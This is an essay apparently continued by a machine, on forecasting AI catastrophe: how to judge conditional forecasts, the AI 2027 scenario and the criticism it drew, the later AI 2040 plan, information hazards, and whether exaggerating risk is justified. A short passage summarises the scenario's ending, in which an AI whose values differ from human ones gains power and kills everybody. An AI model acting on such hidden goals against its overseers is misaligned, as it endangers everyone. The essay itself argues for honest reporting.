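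Critics who compared the predicted 510,000 deaths with the actual number were judging a forecast for a situation that never arose. They could instead have checked its assumptions, such as the 0.9% death rate among infected people, which later studies could measure whatever the government did. Boeken and colleagues mention another method from Covid-19 forecasting, which is to predict only a short time ahead, before any new policy could have much effect.

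A forecaster should be graded on the forecast for the policy that was adopted. Suppose a forecaster says that the risk of an AI disaster is 30% without a law and 5% with one, and a sceptic says that it is 1% either way. The government passes the law and no disaster happens. Someone who thought the two equally likely to be right beforehand should still give the forecaster a 49% chance of being right, because both thought a disaster unlikely with the law in place. Grading the forecaster on the 30% would wrongly lower this to 41%.

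A single quiet year under the law therefore provides almost no evidence about who was right. This helps alarmists, because anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can say that people heeded the warning. To prevent this, forecasters can state in advance which actions would count as heeding it, how much each would lower the risk, and what smaller signs should appear if nobody acts. For example, if a forecaster says that uncontrolled agents will break into more companies every quarter unless developers adopt certain safeguards, outsiders can check whether developers adopted them and whether break-ins increased.

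### What *AI 2027* forecast

The contents of *AI 2027* had to be chosen before anyone knew how readers would respond. In its scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has an AI by March 2027 that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, and its research speeds up fivefold. By November, better AI has made research 250 times as fast, according to a largely critical review in Inference Magazine, also titled *AI 2027*.

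The story then splits into two endings, when a committee of officials and company leaders has to choose between slowing down and staying ahead of China. In one, the committee presses on without making sure the AI shares human values, and the AI eventually kills everybody. In the other, it slows research and spends more on safety. Cures for diseases follow, but most people lose their jobs, and power becomes concentrated among those who control the AI.

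The authors themselves thought some of the details were unlikely. On AXRP, Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the scenario's AI develops. The single most likely course of events can also be faster than a typical one. *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a follow-up post from the AI Futures Project, gives the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. A story of the most likely events leaves out all three. But if they are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one happens, and any of them could delay AI.

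Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks. The introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, says that Vance read the scenario, a stronger claim than the report that he seemed to refer to it. Some people close to government knew of the forecast before it came out because the authors had asked congressional staff and Washington think-tank researchers to comment on a draft.

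### Huang's objection and Kokotajlo's reply

Saffron Huang, who studies the effects of AI on society at Anthropic, objected soon after the scenario came out that trying to predict AI accurately was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She thought that the authors' credentials and smooth story made the near future look inevitable to readers who hadn't thought much about AI. She wanted people to see the future as something they construct. In Reboot's conversation about the scenario, *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she said that a friend who worked on AI safety had found it depressing, and asked how discouraging such people could help.

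Huang feared that the scenario could be self-fulfilling, because readers who think nothing can be done do nothing. She also objected to its form. It has one obvious decision point, the committee's vote, and narrates most other choices as if they were events. She wanted the authors to mark the points where a company or a government could have acted differently.

*AI 2027* says in a footnote, quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, that some people mix prediction with recommendation in order to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, and adds, "We emphatically are not doing this". Huang answered that a hope in a footnote does little to counter the effect of a vivid story.

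By Huang's account, Daniel Kokotajlo replied that he didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy either, but doubted that the team would influence events much. He said policy recommendations would come later and make more sense to people who understood where the world was heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to asking a few powerful people to use their influence privately. Huang thought he was underestimating his influence and asked why the team hadn't waited until the recommendations were ready.

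Kokotajlo admitted to Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview on jasmi.news, that he feared AI companies would put *AI 2027* in their presentations to investors and use its account of China and careless rivals to justify cutting corners on safety. He said this kept him awake at night "a bit". He published anyway because he thought companies that wanted to go faster would find another excuse, and because the public needed to know where AI was heading in order to change course. He compared staying silent to noticing that a bus is heading for a cliff and telling nobody, in case the driver accelerates.

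The claim that a forecast will hardly affect companies is in some tension with the claim that it will do a great deal of good. They can both be true if companies have already heard the arguments for racing, while most other readers are hearing about the danger for the first time. But Kokotajlo offers no measurements of how these different readers respond. Inference Magazine's reviewer doubts that AI would give one country a decisive advantage, but notes that the belief that it might could be enough to start an arms race. The reaction of those developing AI therefore matters as much as that of other readers.

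The team also hoped that other people would write competing scenarios, so that readers would see a range of futures rather than a single certain one. Its contest drew only about 15 entries, most of them poor. Public bets worked better as a check on the authors. The team bet a sceptic, Diego Basch, $100 that AI would reach its superhuman coding milestone by the end of 2028, and asked for conditional bets on what would follow a sudden acceleration.

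### A plan instead of a prediction

The AI Futures Project published its recommendations in July 2026, fifteen months after *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had meant to add them to the first scenario as extra branches, which would have come close to what Huang wanted. Instead, the team wrote a separate story, *AI 2040*, which calls itself "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) presented the story as a call to slow down until the world is ready.

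Under Plan A, the United States and China agree to prevent AI from improving itself too quickly, and each checks that the other complies. They trace AI chips and move them to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the team estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Even with this slowdown, the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. If China won't agree, Lifland favours a fallback, Plan B, under which the United States develops AI as slowly as it can without losing its lead and tries to slow China down too.

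*AI 2040* answers much of Huang's objection, because it tells readers who would have to do what. Its authors openly want people to make it come true, an aim that would be improper in a prediction. The announcement calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for" but doesn't say how likely the governments are to adopt it. That probability would have been useful, because an official who thinks the deal has a 2% chance may reasonably put more work into the fallback than one who thinks it has a 40% chance.

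### Publish, add conditions, tell officials or stay silent

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom distinguishes many kinds. Instructions for making a virus are dangerous because of what they contain, whereas an attention hazard arises when someone points to an idea that others could have found but had overlooked. A probability of catastrophe doesn't teach anyone how to build AI, so the danger in publishing it is mostly that it draws attention to AI's power. The evidence behind the probability may be dangerous because of what it contains, as McCandlish suggested when he defended the redactions in METR's report.

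A forecaster who accepts that an estimate may be hazardous has roughly four options. They differ in how they affect the risk, how far readers can trust the forecaster afterwards, and whether anyone can check the forecast. In the regulation example, the risk was 16.8% if the forecaster withheld the estimate and about 15.1% if the forecaster published it.

A forecast that simply states what the forecaster believes is the easiest kind to check, provided it comes with a date and a definition of the outcome. But a figure alone is little help to a government choosing a policy, and if people act on it and change the outcome, critics can later call it a failed prediction.

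Adding conditions solves those problems and shows readers that they have choices, as Huang asked. But outsiders can directly test only the estimate for the policy that somebody adopts, and a journalist may drop the conditions to make a headline. Even a short qualification can easily get lost, as when the Los Angeles Times summary shortened Hubinger's ten years.

A private briefing can have the best effect. If the government in the example hears the estimate and the rival doesn't, regulation increases without adding to the rush, and the risk falls to 13.4%. But a leak could make things worse than open publication, since a rival may suspect that a secret briefing means a secret programme. If a leak raised the chance of a rush to 60%, the risk would be about 18%. In that case, a private briefing would be better than publication only if the chance of a leak were below about 37%. Anthropic's early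 talks with officials about Mythos are some evidence that private warnings can bring quick action.

Private advice is also the hardest kind to hold forecasters to. An adviser can give an official one figure and the public another, then later claim to have been right. Kokotajlo's objection to having a handful of people pull strings also applies here. Forecasters could reduce the problem by leaving a dated copy of their advice with an independent body, which would publish it after an agreed period. Others could eventually grade the forecast, but they couldn't dispute it before the decision was made.

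Withholding an estimate makes sense if publishing it would reveal something dangerous and couldn't help anyone who is able to act. Otherwise it is a weak safeguard, because other forecasters will publish their estimates, and people who discover that someone hid a high estimate will wonder what else was hidden. Silence can also be informative. If a developer that has published a risk figure every quarter suddenly stops, rivals may assume that its models have improved sharply.

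The best default for most AI risk estimates is to publish them with conditions and an overall figure, and to state what that figure assumes about how readers will respond. Forecasters can withhold technical details that would help someone build or misuse a system. The case for telling officials first is stronger when a warning concerns a specific weakness that they can fix before others exploit it.

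### Changing the number for a good cause

A forecaster may be tempted to publish a false estimate, because in the precaution example, publishing 30% instead of 20% cuts the risk by five percentage points. If the disaster would kill everyone, that reduction would save about 400 million lives on average, and insisting on accuracy can seem self-indulgent by comparison.

Exaggeration helps only if readers don't notice it. Suppose they learn that forecasters inflate their figures by half, and so divide every published number by 1.5. As with the distrustful readers described earlier, the correct figure in the precaution example then rises, from 20% to 22.5%. The earlier exaggeration has therefore raised the risk whenever a forecaster publishes an honest figure. Forecasters could respond by inflating their figures further, but they can't publish a probability above 100%.

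The forecaster must also know which way readers will react. If the precaution and racing responses are equally likely, the honest figure is about 18.4%, and exaggerating it to 30% raises the expected risk to 19%. Understating it as 0% would lower the expected risk by less than one percentage point, a small benefit for a lie that a single leaked email could expose. Bostrom saw a broader danger, that convenient exceptions could destroy fragile norms of truthful reporting. He thought this information hazard might be the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to free speech.

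The best reply is that no forecaster can avoid choosing for effect. Forecasters have to decide when to publish, which conditions to put first and whether to write a table or a story, and these choices have effects even if the forecaster ignores them. With the S-shaped response described earlier, 5% and 35% were both correct, so honesty alone couldn't settle which to announce. A second part of the reply is that a damaged reputation matters little to someone who believes disaster is only months away.

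The reply is right about timing, emphasis and the choice between correct figures, but it doesn't justify a false number. A forecaster can explain that both 5% and 35% would be correct and that 5% leads to a safer world, and readers who understand this have no reason to stop believing the 5%. But if a forecaster admitted raising 20% to 30% for effect, the effect would disappear at once. The argument from urgency also has a practical weakness. When little time is left, officials have to act on warnings before they can check them, so they depend even more on forecasters who didn't inflate their last warning.
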